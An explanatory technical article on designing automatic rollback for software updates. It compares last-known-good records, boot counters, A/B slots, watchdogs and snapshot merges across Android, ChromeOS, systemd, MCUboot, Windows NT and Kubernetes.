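# Rollback design for automated software updates: last-known-good records, probe windows and avoiding rollback loops

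## The decision to keep or undo an update

In an automated software update, a machine replaces one version of a program with another by itself. It fetches, installs and starts the new version, then decides whether to keep it or go back (revert or roll back) to an earlier one. Phones, cloud services and the small computers inside meters and factory equipment all do this.

Refusing all updates would not be safe either. Brooker, writing as an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* that flaws are unavoidable in complex systems, and that an attacker may learn of one at the same time as the people who must fix it. Updates deliver the fixes, but every new version also runs under real conditions for the first time, and Brooker expects it to contain new flaws however well its makers tested it.

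On many devices, nobody is present to judge which of these has happened. In *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, a document of the internet standards body IETF, Moran (2021) expects connected devices to update their firmware (their built-in software) without user involvement. Many have no screen or buttons, and some are in places where sending a person is "cost prohibitive".

### One update, step by step

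Suppose a gateway, a small computer at an unstaffed site that passes readings from local sensors to a distant server, is running version 41 of its software without problems. The server sends it a command to install version 42, which nobody yet knows is broken.

The gateway receives and stores an update request for version 42. It then downloads 42 and writes it to spare storage while version 41 keeps running. Version 42 is now the candidate, meaning it is installed but not yet accepted. The gateway restarts into 42 and a trial begins. A supervisor, a program separate from the one being updated, runs probes, each a single check that passes or fails. If the candidate does well enough, the supervisor commits it, making 42 the version to keep. Otherwise, the supervisor reverts to 41.

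Espressif's *Over The Air Updates (OTA)*, part of the manual for a family of networked chips, shows these states in use. The device labels a freshly installed application "new". At the next restart the bootloader, the small program that runs first and picks what to start, changes the label to "pending verification" before starting the application. The application then tests itself. If it passes, the label changes to "valid", and if it fails, the label changes to "invalid" and the device restarts into the previous application. If the device restarts before the application reports a result, the bootloader finds the label still at "pending verification", changes it to "aborted" and starts the previous application.

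The bootloader records the trial before the candidate runs, so the trial is on record even if the candidate crashes at once, and a candidate that never confirms success counts as failed. MCUboot's *Bootloader*, the design document of an open-source bootloader for small devices, has the same rule: unless the new version marks itself "OK", the next restart brings the old one back. Both designs rely on the candidate itself to confirm that it works. Both also let developers skip the trial. Espressif leaves it off by default, and MCUboot lets them make the new version permanent from the start.

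### What the gateway has to remember

To make this decision, the gateway needs five facts in storage that survives a restart: the version the server requested, the version now running, the last version that passed its trial (the last-known-good record), the versions that failed (the bad-version list), and the number of starts the candidate has used. The gateway should store the first three separately because they differ during an update, even though they match when no update is in progress.

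| Moment | Requested | Running | Last known good | Known bad | Starts used by 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 41 | 41 | 41 | none | 0 |
| 42 in storage, not started | 42 | 41 | 41 | none | 0 |
| 42 on trial | 42 | 42 | 41 | none | 1 |
| After reverting | 42 | 41 | 41 | 42 | 1 |
| If 42 had passed instead | 42 | 42 | 42 | none | 1 |

Suppose a single field, "current version", records both the running version and the last known good one. When the device updates from version 41 to 42 and starts 42, the field changes to 42. If 42 then crashes, the supervisor checks the field to find which version to restore, reads 42, and starts it again. Version 41 may still be intact in storage, but no record points to it, and the next download may overwrite it. Espressif's software guards against this overwrite by not allowing another update to begin while the running application is unconfirmed.

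Storing the requested version and the running version in one field causes errors that are harder to notice. After a gateway tries version 42 and rolls back to 41, the field could hold either number. If it holds 42, the server's records show the wrong running version. If it holds 41, the server can't distinguish a gateway that rejected 42 from one that never received the request. The gateway also needs the bad-version list at this point. Without it, the gateway installs 42 again because 42 is still requested and 41 is running.

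Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, met this problem with the settings of the kubelet, its agent program on each machine. The original design proposal, *Dynamic Kubelet Configuration*, keeps the intended configuration on the central server. Each machine keeps a "current" file, a "last-known-good" file, a list of bad configurations with the time and reason for each, and a list of startup times that the kubelet can use to detect a crash loop. Even with these separate records, the name "current" is ambiguous. The proposal describes "current" as the configuration in use, but after a rollback the "current" file still names the rejected configuration while the machine runs on the last-known-good one.

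*Dynamic Kubelet Configuration* (2018), the Kubernetes release announcement, describes how each machine reports its assigned, active and last-known-good configurations separately. In Kubernetes' published field definitions, the active configuration can be either the assigned or the last-known-good one, depending on whether the assigned configuration produced an error. Kubernetes removed the feature in version 1.24. MCUboot uses a "copy done" flag to record that a version is completely in place and a separate "image OK" flag to record that it works.

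### Two ways to be wrong

A supervisor can err by keeping a bad version or by undoing a good one. A stricter trial makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so how strict the trial should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that monitors updates as they spread through Microsoft's Azure cloud and stops those it identifies as causing faults. Across more than 1,200 regional deployments of Azure's management services, the system raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 real faults, or about 95%. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%. Recall normally means the share of real faults caught, but this figure fits better with the share of approved deployments that turned out to be sound.

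A false alarm at Azure holds back a change that somebody needs and sends engineers looking for a fault that isn't there. Li and colleagues add that engineers then stop trusting later alarms. One of their cases suggests that distrust can let a faulty update continue. A team had Gandalf's decision overridden because it believed, from past experience, that the failures were unrelated to its update. Gandalf flagged the update again at the next stage, and the team then found the bug in its own code.

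A service like Azure can try an update on a few machines first, and it has engineers to call. But Brooker estimates that a few minutes of downtime in a critical cloud system could directly affect millions of people. Reverting is also more complicated in the cloud. AWS explains that on a single device, one version replaces the other in one step, while in a fleet of servers, old and new versions run side by side for a while and have to read each other's data.

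If a phone keeps a bad version that will not start, its owner has to work through recovery steps. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* warns that installing a factory image, the last resort, erases everything on the phone. Undoing a good version usually only delays new features and fixes, which the owner may never notice.

The gateway has no owner nearby and no similar machines on which to test the update first. If version 42 breaks the network link and stays installed, the gateway can't receive further instructions and somebody has to drive out. If version 42 works but the supervisor reverts it, the site keeps running on 41 and the server can send the update request again. The first mistake is harder to correct, which is a reason to treat silence as failure. This argument is weaker when the update fixes a vulnerability that attackers can use. In early 2018, Azure rushed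 out a fix for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, to millions of machines, and a needless reversal would have made them vulnerable again.

### What can break along the way

Moran requires that a device not fail if power or the network drops at any point during an update. Writing version 42 into spare storage leaves version 41 intact if the download is interrupted. The device's stored record of the update also needs protection. Espressif keeps its record in two areas of flash memory that the device erases and writes independently, with a counter to show which is newer, so a power cut during a write should leave one good copy. MCUboot usually swaps the old and new versions between two places in memory, piece by piece, and logs each step so that it can resume the swap after a reset.

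A candidate may also never start. It then cannot report its own failure, so something that runs before it has to detect the failure, often using a boot counter.

A candidate that starts and then works badly is harder to catch. Version 42 might pass every probe in its first hour but lose the network link once a day. Li and colleagues describe an Azure fault that became apparent more than 32 hours after deployment. In another case, a faulty update deleted an important folder with no immediate effect. A customer later updated a different component, which failed when it tried to access the missing folder, and Gandalf wrongly identified the customer's update as the cause.

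A broken updater is easy to overlook because the device seems healthy. Moran notes that the code for fetching new firmware is most likely part of the application, not the bootloader, so version 42 could forward every sensor reading correctly and still be unable to install version 43. According to Moran, a device with invalid firmware can recover only if the bootloader starts another valid version already on the device or obtains a new one. A gateway whose bootloader cannot download firmware has only the first option, and it loses that option once it commits 42 and overwrites 41. The bootloader itself has the least fallback. Moran assumes that at least a minimal core of it never changes, and Espressif classes bootloader updates as "unsafe" because a power cut during the final copy can leave a device unable to start.

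A fault that appears after an update may have nothing to do with it. Li and colleagues plot failures caused by defective firmware that occurred both before and after an operating-system update on more than 200 clusters of Azure machines. On Espressif's chips, the bootloader reverts a working application if the power is cut during its first start, and the only remedy in the manual is for developers to finish the self-test quickly.

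In the worst case, which the Kubernetes proposal calls a dead-end state, a crash loop with some other cause puts a good configuration on the bad list, and the kubelet reverts but keeps crashing. The repair then has to come from outside, and whoever makes it must also take the good configuration off the list. The gateway could end up in a similar state if the mobile network went down on the night of the update. Version 42 would fail the "can reach the server" probe, and the supervisor would revert to 41, which could not reach the server either. That second failure removes most of the evidence against 42. If the supervisor still lists 42 as bad, the gateway will keep refusing the update after the network returns.

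### Two meanings of "rollback"

Security engineers use "rollback" to mean something a device should prevent. In Android's *Use Verified Boot*, "rollback protection" defends against an attacker who gains temporary control of a phone, installs an older version of Android with a known security hole, restarts into it, and uses the hole to take over the phone permanently. To block this, the phone records the most recent version in tamper-evident storage and will not start any older version.

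Automatic reversion has to start an old version, which rollback protection is designed to prevent. Espressif calls the two features "app rollback" and "anti-rollback". When both are enabled, a chip can revert only to a version at or above its version floor, the oldest version it will still run.

The two conflicted in Google's May 2026 update for Pixel phones. 9to5Google quotes the company's warning that on four Pixel 10 models the update raises the minimum bootloader version the phone will accept. A Pixel has two slots, each able to hold a complete system, and after the update the inactive slot still holds the old bootloader. If someone then installs a build that fails to start, the phone falls back to the inactive slot, as designed, but the bootloader there is below the minimum, so the phone will not start at all. Google gave the same warning about its May 2025 update. Google's remedy is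 to install the full update a second time, after the first successful start, so that both slots hold a version the phone will accept.

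## Two copies and a boot counter

A Pixel phone has two slots, each a full set of system partitions, which are sections of storage that the phone treats as separate disks. The phone runs from one slot and an update writes only to the other, so the update doesn't overwrite the running system. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* says that an update may not change any partition that the running slot uses, including partitions that exist only once.

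Suppose the gateway has the same layout. Version 41 runs from slot A, and slot B still holds version 40 from before the last update. Version 42 will go into slot B.

The bootloader chooses between the slots by reading three labels. A "bootable" slot contains a correct system that the device can start. The "active" slot is the one the bootloader will start next, which may differ from the one running now. A "successful" slot has started before and passed its checks, so this label serves as the last-known-good record. If a bootable slot uses up its permitted starts without being labeled successful, the bootloader labels it unbootable and makes the other slot active.

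### An Android update, with the power failing at each step

Until the restart, version 41 does all the work through a background program named update_engine. The table shows the labels after each step and what the gateway would do if the power failed at that point.

| Step | Slot A (version 41) | Slot B | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label slot A successful | active, successful | bootable, holds 40 | 41 starts, and 40 is still available |
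| Label slot B unbootable | active, successful | unbootable | 41 starts, and 40 is no longer available |
| Write 42 into slot B | active, successful | unbootable, part 40 and part 42 | 41 starts and has to retry the update |
| Check slot B against its hashes | active, successful | unbootable, complete | 41 starts and has to retry the update |
| Make slot B active | successful | active, bootable | 42 starts, and its trial begins early |
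| Restart into 42 | successful | active, bootable | 42 starts again, with one start fewer left |
| Label slot B successful | successful | active, successful | 42 starts |

The first two steps stop the bootloader from falling back to slot B while it holds a mixture of two versions. In Android Open Source Project's *libboot_control.cpp* (2015), the reference code for these labels, only labeling a slot unbootable clears its successful label. Making the slot active leaves that label in place, so if update_engine skipped the unbootable step, version 42 would inherit version 40's successful label.

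To write version 42, update_engine downloads a list of operations and carries them out in order, such as unpacking a block of data or patching an old one. Since Android 8.0, it has been able to write each piece straight into the unused slot as it arrives, which takes only about 100 KiB of temporary space. It then reads all of slot B back and compares its hash, a short value computed from the data, with the expected one. The update can also include a program from version 42 that runs while version 41 is still running, and an error in that program normally stops the update.

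Up to this point, a power cut only delays the update, because slot A is still active. Once slot B is active, a power cut has the same effect as the planned restart.

The record that holds the labels can also be corrupted. Android's reference code stores a checksum with it and builds a new record if the two don't match. The new record labels the running slot successful and gives every slot seven starts. According to a comment in the code, the bootloader should already have repaired any damage before starting the system, so this is a fallback. Rebuilding the record discards the old labels and start counts. Because this code treats any slot with starts left as bootable, a half-written slot B would look usable again, and Android would depend on its integrity checks to refuse the damaged system.

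Those checks also decide whether slot B passes its trial. After the restart, a program named update_verifier reads the parts of slot B that the update package lists. As it reads, dm-verity, a Linux kernel component, compares the data with stored checksums. This happens before Android starts the services that could make irreversible changes. If everything matches, update_verifier marks slot B as successful.

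The reference code gives a newly activated slot six boot attempts, so the trial can continue after a single badly timed power cut that would end it on Espressif's chips.

### What a successful slot can still get wrong

The Android Open Source Project expects a successful slot to be able to "boot, run, and update itself". This standard leaves out most of what an owner cares about. When an update begins, update_engine labels the running slot successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, because a system that can begin an update can also receive a repair. If version 42 started normally but never forwarded a sensor reading, it could still be labeled successful, and the server could send version 43 to fix it.

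The repair, version 43, has to go into slot A, so update_engine marks the fallback, version 41, as unbootable and overwrites the only copy. If 43 then fails to start, the gateway returns to 42, which never forwarded a reading.

Even when 42 is healthy, the gateway has only one version it can start while writing 43. ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system, has the same gap. Chromium's *Disk format* reserves two partition numbers for a possible third slot, which would help if the running system became corrupted and crashed during an update, but describes that case as too rare to justify the space in the first version.

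The update_verifier check is also narrower than Android's definition. Version 42 could pass with intact data but a broken updater that can't install version 43. ChromeOS tests the updater more directly. According to Chromium's *File System/Autoupdate*, a start is successful if the updater process launches. Launching is weaker evidence than completing an update, but the test catches an updater that crashes immediately.

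### Counting starts from outside the candidate

If version 42 crashes in its first second, neither update_verifier nor an updater can run, so the failure can be detected only from the bootloader's count of boot attempts.

The clearest boot counter is in systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems, because the count is visible in a file name. The systemd bootloader reads one small file, or boot entry, for each version it can start. An administrator turns on counting by saving a number, such as 3, in a settings file. When the gateway installs version 42, its entry is then named `42+3.conf`. In the walkthrough that systemd's developers give, a version that never starts properly goes through these names:

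| Restart | Name the bootloader finds | Name it writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `42+3.conf` | `42+2-1.conf` | 42 starts and crashes |
| 2 | `42+2-1.conf` | `42+1-2.conf` | 42 starts and crashes |
| 3 | `42+1-2.conf` | `42+0-3.conf` | 42 starts and crashes |
| 4 | `42+0-3.conf` | no change | the bootloader starts 41 |

The number after the plus sign is how many boot attempts the candidate has left, and the number after the minus sign is how many it has used. The documentation defines the second number as failed attempts, but the bootloader increments it before each boot, so it includes the attempt in progress.

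When the counter reaches zero, the bootloader treats version 42 as bad. It keeps the entry but sorts it below every entry that is not bad, so version 41 is listed first.

Suppose version 42 crashes on its first start, perhaps because a disk was slow to respond, and works on its second. The entry is `42+1-2.conf` while 42 is running. A systemd service named systemd-bless-boot marks the start as successful, but it can't run until the system reaches a milestone called boot-complete.target. Developers can attach their own checks to that milestone, and systemd supplies one that looks for failed services. When every check has passed, systemd-bless-boot renames the entry to `42.conf`. The bootloader stops counting because the name no longer contains a counter, and version 42 is committed.

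The walkthrough also includes a check for desktop computers, which passes one minute after a user has logged in and opened a program. Nobody ever logs in to the gateway, so if its developers copied that check, version 42 would never be approved, even if it worked perfectly. Systemd's counter does not stop a running system, so at first the gateway would keep running with the entry at `42+2-1.conf`. The next two power cuts, perhaps months apart, would bring the count down to zero, and the third would return the gateway to version 41 for no visible reason.

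When a check fails outright, the system doesn't have to wait for the count to run out. Developers can configure a service to restart the machine if the service fails, and a single command marks the current boot entry bad so that the bootloader won't try it again.

### When the candidate hangs

A boot counter changes only when the machine restarts. If version 42 freezes halfway through starting, the count stays the same. The gateway therefore needs a watchdog, a timer in separate hardware that forces a restart unless software stops it in time.

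CentOS Automotive SIG's *Unattended updates using OSTree* describes the procedure for cars, which also have nobody to choose an older version from a boot menu. OSTree installs complete versions of a Linux system side by side. The old version starts the watchdog timer before switching to the new one. If the new version starts and passes its checks, it stops the timer. If it hangs, the timer runs out and resets the processor. The bootloader must also treat the new version as a trial, or the reset would only start the same version again.

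The old version has to start the watchdog timer because the new version might freeze before it could do so. The timer must also keep running through the restart. The group built its demonstration on QEMU, a program that simulates a computer. QEMU's own simulated watchdogs reset whenever the system restarts, so the group wrote a separate one with a 30-second limit.

In the demonstration, the new version contains a service that is deliberately slow to start. The 30-second limit expires, the watchdog resets the machine, and the old version comes back. The rollback works, but it rejects a version that was only slow. A watchdog cannot distinguish a slow start from a hang, so the limit has to exceed the longest healthy start, including any one-time work that follows an update.

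### The same facts, stored in different places

ChromeOS stores its boot counter in spare bits of the partition table, which lists where each partition begins. For each slot, four bits hold its priority, four hold the number of boot attempts left, and one records whether it has booted successfully. The firmware picks the highest-priority slot that has either booted successfully or has attempts left, then checks its signature. If the slot has not yet booted successfully, the firmware subtracts one attempt before running it.

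The installer code in ChromiumOS's *chromeos postinst* (2012) gives an update six boot attempts. For a first installation, it sets the success bit in advance because there is no older system to return to. A developer's note in OmniROM's *update_engine* mentions a fallback that always marks the system good 45 seconds after boot.

Chromium's *chromeos setgoodkernel* script then sets the number of remaining starts to zero, since a successful slot no longer needs them. Android's reference code sets this number to one, because zero means unbootable there. A repair tool that applied Android's rule to a ChromeOS record would treat a healthy slot as unbootable.

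Flatcar, a Linux system for servers that shares ancestry with ChromeOS, uses the same kind of record but allows a new version only one start. By default, Flatcar labels the new version successful when the updater starts. Its developers also show how to delay the updater until an important service, such as a web server, is running. If the service isn't running when a timer expires, the machine restarts into the old version. Their example uses 60 seconds to keep the demonstration short, but they suggest 10 minutes or more for real use. The timer runs inside the new version, so it can catch a web server that won't start but not a frozen kernel.

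Flatcar's developers apply this test only to the first start after an update, because otherwise a web server that failed on an ordinary day would make the machine restart repeatedly. Their trial of the method also shows its main weakness, which is that it can reject an update because of a fault that was already there. They create a file that prevents the web server from starting, confirm that it works by restarting the server under the old version, and then install the update. The machine returns to the old version, as they intended, but the web server is still down because the file is on a partition that both versions share.

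Greenboot, a set of health checks for OSTree systems, stores a boot counter in a small file belonging to the GRUB bootloader. According to the CentOS group, greenboot sets `boot_counter` just before the restart, and GRUB decrements it at each boot. If a required check fails, greenboot restarts the machine. When the count runs out, GRUB boots the old version, and greenboot then makes the rollback permanent. If the checks pass, greenboot deletes the counter and sets `boot_success` to 1.

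Red Hat's *The greenboot health check framework*, which covers MicroShift, a small version of Kubernetes for remote devices, gives a default of three tries. MicroShift's health check waits up to 10 minutes for each service, and 10 minutes longer after each restart. Red Hat's sample logs show the counter at 2 during a 10-minute wait and at 0 just before a rollback, which fits three starts. A service that never came up would therefore delay the rollback by 10, 20 and then 30 minutes, or an hour in total. That would be acceptable for a gateway that reports once a day, but a device that controls a pump would need a shorter limit.

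Deleting the counter after a version passes is as important as setting it, because GRUB can eventually abandon that version if it keeps lowering a leftover counter. Red Hat's bug report *Greenboot boot_counter variable not getting unset* describes a release in which the script that should have cleared the counter referred to two different files. A leftover counter could also affect the next update, because the newer greenboot code in Docs.rs' *greenboot 0.0.1* does not replace a valid existing counter. The next candidate would get whatever number of starts remained.

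MCUboot has no counter. It records the result of its single trial start in a trailer, a block of data at the end of each slot. It swaps the two versions because on many small chips software can run only from one fixed place in memory. One of its methods uses a spare area and moves each region of the slots in three steps:

1. It copies a region of version 42 into the spare area and erases the original.
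2. It copies the matching region of version 41 into the gap and erases that original.
3. It copies the region of version 42 from the spare area to where 41 was.

MCUboot adds a separate progress record for each step, because flash memory cannot overwrite an old record without erasing a whole block. No matter when the power fails, a complete copy of each region exists somewhere. To revert, MCUboot swaps the two versions back and marks version 41 as confirmed. Without that mark, MCUboot would detect an unconfirmed version in the main slot at the next restart and swap the broken one back in.

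The exchanges also wear out the memory. For flash that survives 10,000 erasures, MCUboot's developers calculate that a 150 KB program with a 4 KB spare area can go through about 267 exchanges. A failed trial uses two exchanges, so a gateway that kept retrying version 42 would reach the limit after about 133 failures. Raising the spare area to 16 KB allows about 1,067 exchanges.

| System | Where it stores the trial | Starts allowed | What ends the trial with a commit |
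|---|---|---|---|
| Android | a record with a checksum | 6 in the reference code | update_verifier finds the data intact |
| ChromeOS | partition table | 6 | the updater launches, or 45 seconds pass |
| Flatcar | partition table | 1 | the updater starts, after an optional health check |
| OSTree with greenboot | GRUB's settings file | 3 | every required check passes |
| systemd | name of the boot entry | chosen by the administrator | every check attached to boot-complete.target passes |
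| MCUboot | trailer at the end of each slot | 1 | the new version marks itself "OK" |

Manufacturers can change these numbers. The Android Open Source Project's (2020) code for Pixel phones allows three starts, and the function that marks a start successful also raises the version floor. Allowing only one start returns the device to the old version fastest, but a single power cut can then make it reject a good update. Allowing six lets the device tolerate several interrupted starts, but it may spend six full timeouts on a version that will never work. The gateway should be allowed at least two or three starts, because the power at its site is unreliable and a failed start only reduces its uptime.

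Android's labels omit two of the five facts the gateway needs. They don't record which version the server requested, and they describe a slot rather than the version in it. A label marking slot B unbootable is valid only until update_engine writes to that slot again. If the server still requests version 42, the gateway can download it again and give it another six starts. A systemd entry has the version in its name, so `42+0-3.conf` works as a crude bad-version list for as long as the file exists.

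### Snapshots in place of a second copy

Two full copies take up a lot of storage. Android now calls that design "legacy", and the Android Open Source Project's *Virtual A/B overview* describes its replacement. The phone keeps one full copy of most partitions. An update writes only its changes to a separate area called a snapshot and leaves the original data unchanged. To run version 42, the phone reads new blocks from the snapshot where they exist and original blocks everywhere else. To go back to 41, it ignores the snapshot. Only the partitions that the bootloader uses still have two full copies.

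Based on figures from Pixel phones, two full copies permanently take up 9 GB. The snapshot design takes up 4.5 GB, plus 3.8 GB during an update, or 2.1 GB if the phone compresses the snapshot. It therefore frees 4.5 GB between updates and, with compression, reduces peak use from 9 GB to 6.6 GB.

After version 42 starts successfully, the phone merges the snapshot, copying the new blocks over the old ones. A comment in e Foundation's copy of the Android code ties the start of a merge to the update being marked successful. Until then, the phone has to keep the snapshot. In *libsnapshot*, Anderson changed the code to delete a snapshot only when the merge is complete or update_engine cancels the update. If the phone starts from the old slot instead, the code leaves a marker so that update_engine can try to cancel the update.

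The phone can't revert once merging has overwritten the first block of 41, because the original data is then a mix of the two versions. If the power fails during a merge, the phone continues it after restarting. Android Open Source Project's *Implement Virtual A/B* lets a technician use bootloader commands to switch slots while the snapshot is waiting, but requires the bootloader to refuse once merging has begun.

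The merge is short, taking 77 to 133 seconds on a Pixel 8 Pro, depending on the type of update and the compression method. Stronger compression made the snapshot smaller but the merge slower. For an update that contained only changes, zstd reduced the snapshot from 4.76 GB to 2.05 GB but lengthened the merge from 77 to 133 seconds.

With two full copies, version 41 survives until the next update begins, which could be weeks after version 42 passed its trial. With a snapshot, version 41 can disappear within minutes of the first good start. If version 42 drops the network link once a day, a gateway with two full copies can still return to 41 when someone notices, but one that merged its snapshot immediately cannot. It could delay the merge until it had run normally for several days, but the snapshot would take up storage for that long.

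## What makes a version known good

A phone that merges its snapshot after one successful start discards the previous version, 41, because a single label marks the new one as good. That label is only as reliable as the test behind it and the program that writes it. Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system of the 1990s, kept such a record, called Last Known Good.

### Windows NT and the first logon

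Windows NT kept the settings it needed for starting, such as which drivers and services to load, in a group called a control set. According to Microsoft's *What Happens When You Start Your Computer*, a chapter of the manual for version 4.0, the kernel copied the control set in use early in each startup and kept later changes out of the copy. Once a user logged on, the system saved this copy as the last-known-good control set.

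If a driver marked "severe" or "critical" failed, Windows NT automatically restarted with the last-known-good set. If that set was already in use, Windows continued starting up after a severe failure but stopped after a critical one. A separate value named "Failed" recorded which set the user had abandoned.

A logon is a fairly demanding test for a desktop computer, because it needs a working disk, keyboard and screen. Microsoft's *Information on Last Known Good Control Set* (1993) gives the example of a new video driver that sets a resolution the computer can't display, so Windows starts but the owner sees nothing. Microsoft advises against logging on, because an owner who typed the password correctly at the blank screen would replace the working settings with the broken ones. According to *Troubleshooting by Using the Last Known Good Configuration*, the owner should wait for the disk to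 fall quiet, switch off or reset the computer, and then choose the saved set from a menu.

If a setting caused a failure after logon, even a minute later, the last-known-good set was no help because it already contained that setting. Windows also kept only one such set, so changes made more than one successful start earlier were in it too. Later versions of Windows monitor for failures slightly longer. According to Microsoft's *Windows Recovery Environment (Windows RE) Overview*, they open a separate repair system after two consecutive unexpected shutdowns, each within two minutes of a completed start.

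On a machine like the gateway, where nobody logs on, the record would never change. Microsoft's *Automatically Starting Services* describes the logon as only the default test. An administrator can replace it with a boot verification program, which looks for problems and reports whether the start succeeded. Windows 2000 included a simple one, and Microsoft's *BootVerification* says administrators typically ran it after their most important applications had loaded. On the gateway, such a program could wait until the server had acknowledged a sensor reading before reporting success.

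Whatever the test, some program has to report the result, and that program can fail unnoticed. Novell's IntranetWare client, which connected Windows computers to Novell's servers, replaced Microsoft's logon module with its own. Microsoft's *Last Known Good Returns to Default Settings on WinNT 4.0* explains that the replacement never updated the last-known-good record. People who chose Last Known Good therefore got back the settings from just after setup, or from the day they installed the client. Microsoft had no fix. Windows NT 3.51 could have the same problem without Novell's client, according to a Microsoft article kept by KnowledgeBase Archive, because a bug stopped the logon program from reporting success.

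These computers started normally every day, so their owners had no reason to look at the record until they needed it. The gateway can avoid this problem by sending the server the version and date in its last-known-good record along with its readings. If the server should receive version 41 but receives version 12, somebody can repair the record while the gateway still works.

### The kubelet's trial, as designed and as shipped

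The 2017 Kubernetes design for changing the settings of the kubelet, the agent on each machine, required a new configuration to outlast a trial period before the kubelet could record it as last known good. The design treated a configuration as certainly bad if the kubelet couldn't read it or if it failed validation (a check that the settings are legal). It treated frequent restarts during the trial as weaker evidence, because something else could be causing them. Kubernetes planned to use both kinds of evidence and to let administrators set the restart limit anywhere from 0 to 10.

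The plan was to read the trial period and the restart limit from the configuration on trial. An administrator could then give a risky change a longer trial, but a mistaken configuration could set its own trial to one second. A safer supervisor would take these values from the version it has already committed, or let a candidate lengthen its trial but never shorten it.

The code that followed, in the kubelet's configuration controller (Kubernetes, 2017), is simpler and fixes the trial at ten minutes. When the kubelet starts, it loads and validates the assigned configuration. If both steps succeed, it uses that configuration and checks, immediately and then every ten seconds, whether more than ten minutes have passed since the assignment. If they have, it records the configuration as last known good. The code doesn't count restarts, and it returns to the last-known-good configuration only when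 the assigned one fails to load or validate.

Suppose configuration A works, and an administrator assigns configuration B. Every setting in B is valid, but together they make the kubelet crash after about two minutes.

| Time | What happens | Assigned | Last known good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The kubelet saves B and restarts | B | A |
| 12:02 | The kubelet crashes, restarts, and B loads and validates again | B | A |
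| 12:04 to 12:10 | The same thing happens every two minutes | B | A |
| Seconds after 12:10 | The kubelet finds that ten minutes have passed and records B | B | B |
| 12:12 | The kubelet crashes again | B | B |

The kubelet never goes back to A, because a crash isn't one of the conditions for falling back. After 12:10 it has also lost its record of A. If the administrator now assigns configuration C with a typo that fails validation, the kubelet falls back to B and keeps crashing.

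The timer compares the clock with the time the assignment last changed, so it doesn't measure running time either. If the machine lost power at 12:01 and came back at 13:00, the kubelet could record B within seconds, before B had run for two minutes. A forward jump in the clock would have the same effect, and could easily happen on a gateway that has no clock battery and gets its time from the network.

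The Kubernetes 1.22 edition of *Reconfigure a Node's Kubelet in a Live Cluster* documents this rule as a "10-minute grace period" and says the details are not guaranteed. The API reference describes a more ambitious aim, to promote a configuration once the machine determines that it is "stable and correct". It also requires the configuration to be active when the ten minutes end. This excludes a configuration the kubelet has rejected, but B becomes active every time it loads, so it meets the condition between crashes.

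The simpler code has an advantage because it doesn't count restarts, so it can't wrongly attribute crashes to a configuration. In a staffed cluster, ten minutes may also be long enough for an administrator to notice a crashing machine and assign A again. But nobody is watching at the gateway's site, and letting the timer run while version 42 is failing adds no evidence that it works. The supervisor should count only the time when version 42 is running and passing its probes.

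### Why Kubernetes removed the feature

The official reasons for removing the feature in version 1.24, given in Kubernetes' *KEP-281*, are mostly about maintenance. The feature had been in beta since 2018, nobody came forward to make it stable, and removing it would simplify the code and make the kubelet more reliable. The developers heard one complaint when they announced that they would retire it.

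KEP-281 doesn't mention the promotion rule, so the removal doesn't prove that crashing configurations were a common problem. It reports that the main feedback was a need for "better reliability promises" and for limits on which settings people could change this way. Some vendors were already distributing kubelet settings by other means. Kubernetes' *KEP-3983* (2023), the plan for a successor, notes that reconciling several sources of settings with a last known good state was "complicated".

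The successor is a directory of settings files that the kubelet merges with its main configuration when it starts. Kubernetes (2025) declared it ready for production in version 1.35. The directory has no trial or last-known-good record. An invalid file can prevent the kubelet from starting until somebody corrects or removes the file.

The tool that writes the files therefore has to handle any automatic return to the old settings. KEP-281 recommends having a separate tool change the file and restart the kubelet. Because that tool keeps running when the kubelet crashes, it can judge the new settings better than the kubelet can. This helps only if developers program the tool to test the new settings, and many tools that copy files to machines only report that the copy succeeded.

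### Writing the record and keeping what it names

Once version 42 passes its trial, the gateway has to change its last-known-good record from 41 to 42. The change must be atomic, meaning that a power cut leaves either the complete old record or the complete new one.

Windows NT saved its last-known-good settings by writing the data first and changing a pointer last. Russinovich (2006), in *Monitoring Registry Activity During the Boot Process*, traced the sequence with a tool that logs every access to Windows' settings. The program that starts services creates a new control set and copies the saved settings into it. When the copy is complete, the program changes the value LastKnownGood to point to the new set. If the power fails during the copying, LastKnownGood still points to the old set, which is unchanged.

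On a Linux gateway, the supervisor can get the same result with an ordinary file:

1. Write the new record to a temporary file.
2. Force the file's contents out of memory and onto the storage device.
3. Rename the temporary file over the old record.

Skipping the second step is a common mistake. The system may then save the new name before the contents, and a power cut between the two can leave an empty record. Chips without a file system can alternate between two copies of the record, as Espressif's do.

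The record also has to identify one exact version. An administrator assigns a kubelet configuration by name, but the contents behind that name can change, so the kubelet stores a unique identifier and a revision number that together identify one saved copy. If the gateway's record contained "stable" instead of 41, it would no longer identify the known-good version once somebody published a different one under that label.

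A correct record is useless if the version it names no longer exists. In one of Microsoft's examples, somebody copies a new driver over one already in use. The control set doesn't change, because it contains only the instruction to load that driver, so returning to the last-known-good set loads the new file again. Kubernetes saved each configuration in its own directory. The first edition of its instructions, for version 1.8, warns that a machine may keep an old configuration "for an indefinite period of time", even after the administrator has deleted it from the server. The concern is that the machine might still revert to that configuration, but keeping it is an advantage for recovery.

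Configurations are small, but a copy of version 41 takes up a whole slot, so the gateway can't keep everything. Any program that frees space should read the last-known-good record before it deletes a version. When the gateway commits 42, it should save the new record before releasing 41. If it released 41 first, a power cut between the two steps would leave a record pointing to a deleted version.

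After a promotion, the kubelet's assigned and last-known-good configurations are the same saved copy, so a disk fault can damage both. If that happens, the kubelet fails to load either one and returns an error without trying the local settings that the machine was set up with. It would have used those settings if there had been no last-known-good record. According to a comment in the code, a configuration that fails after its trial probably indicates disk corruption, and downloading it again is a possible future fix.

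Those local settings are the baseline, the version a machine falls back to when it has no other. The 2017 design treats the baseline as good from the beginning, so the kubelet would validate it every time it started and refuse to run if it was invalid, even when a newer configuration was available from the server. This was meant to expose a badly prepared machine while somebody was still setting it up.

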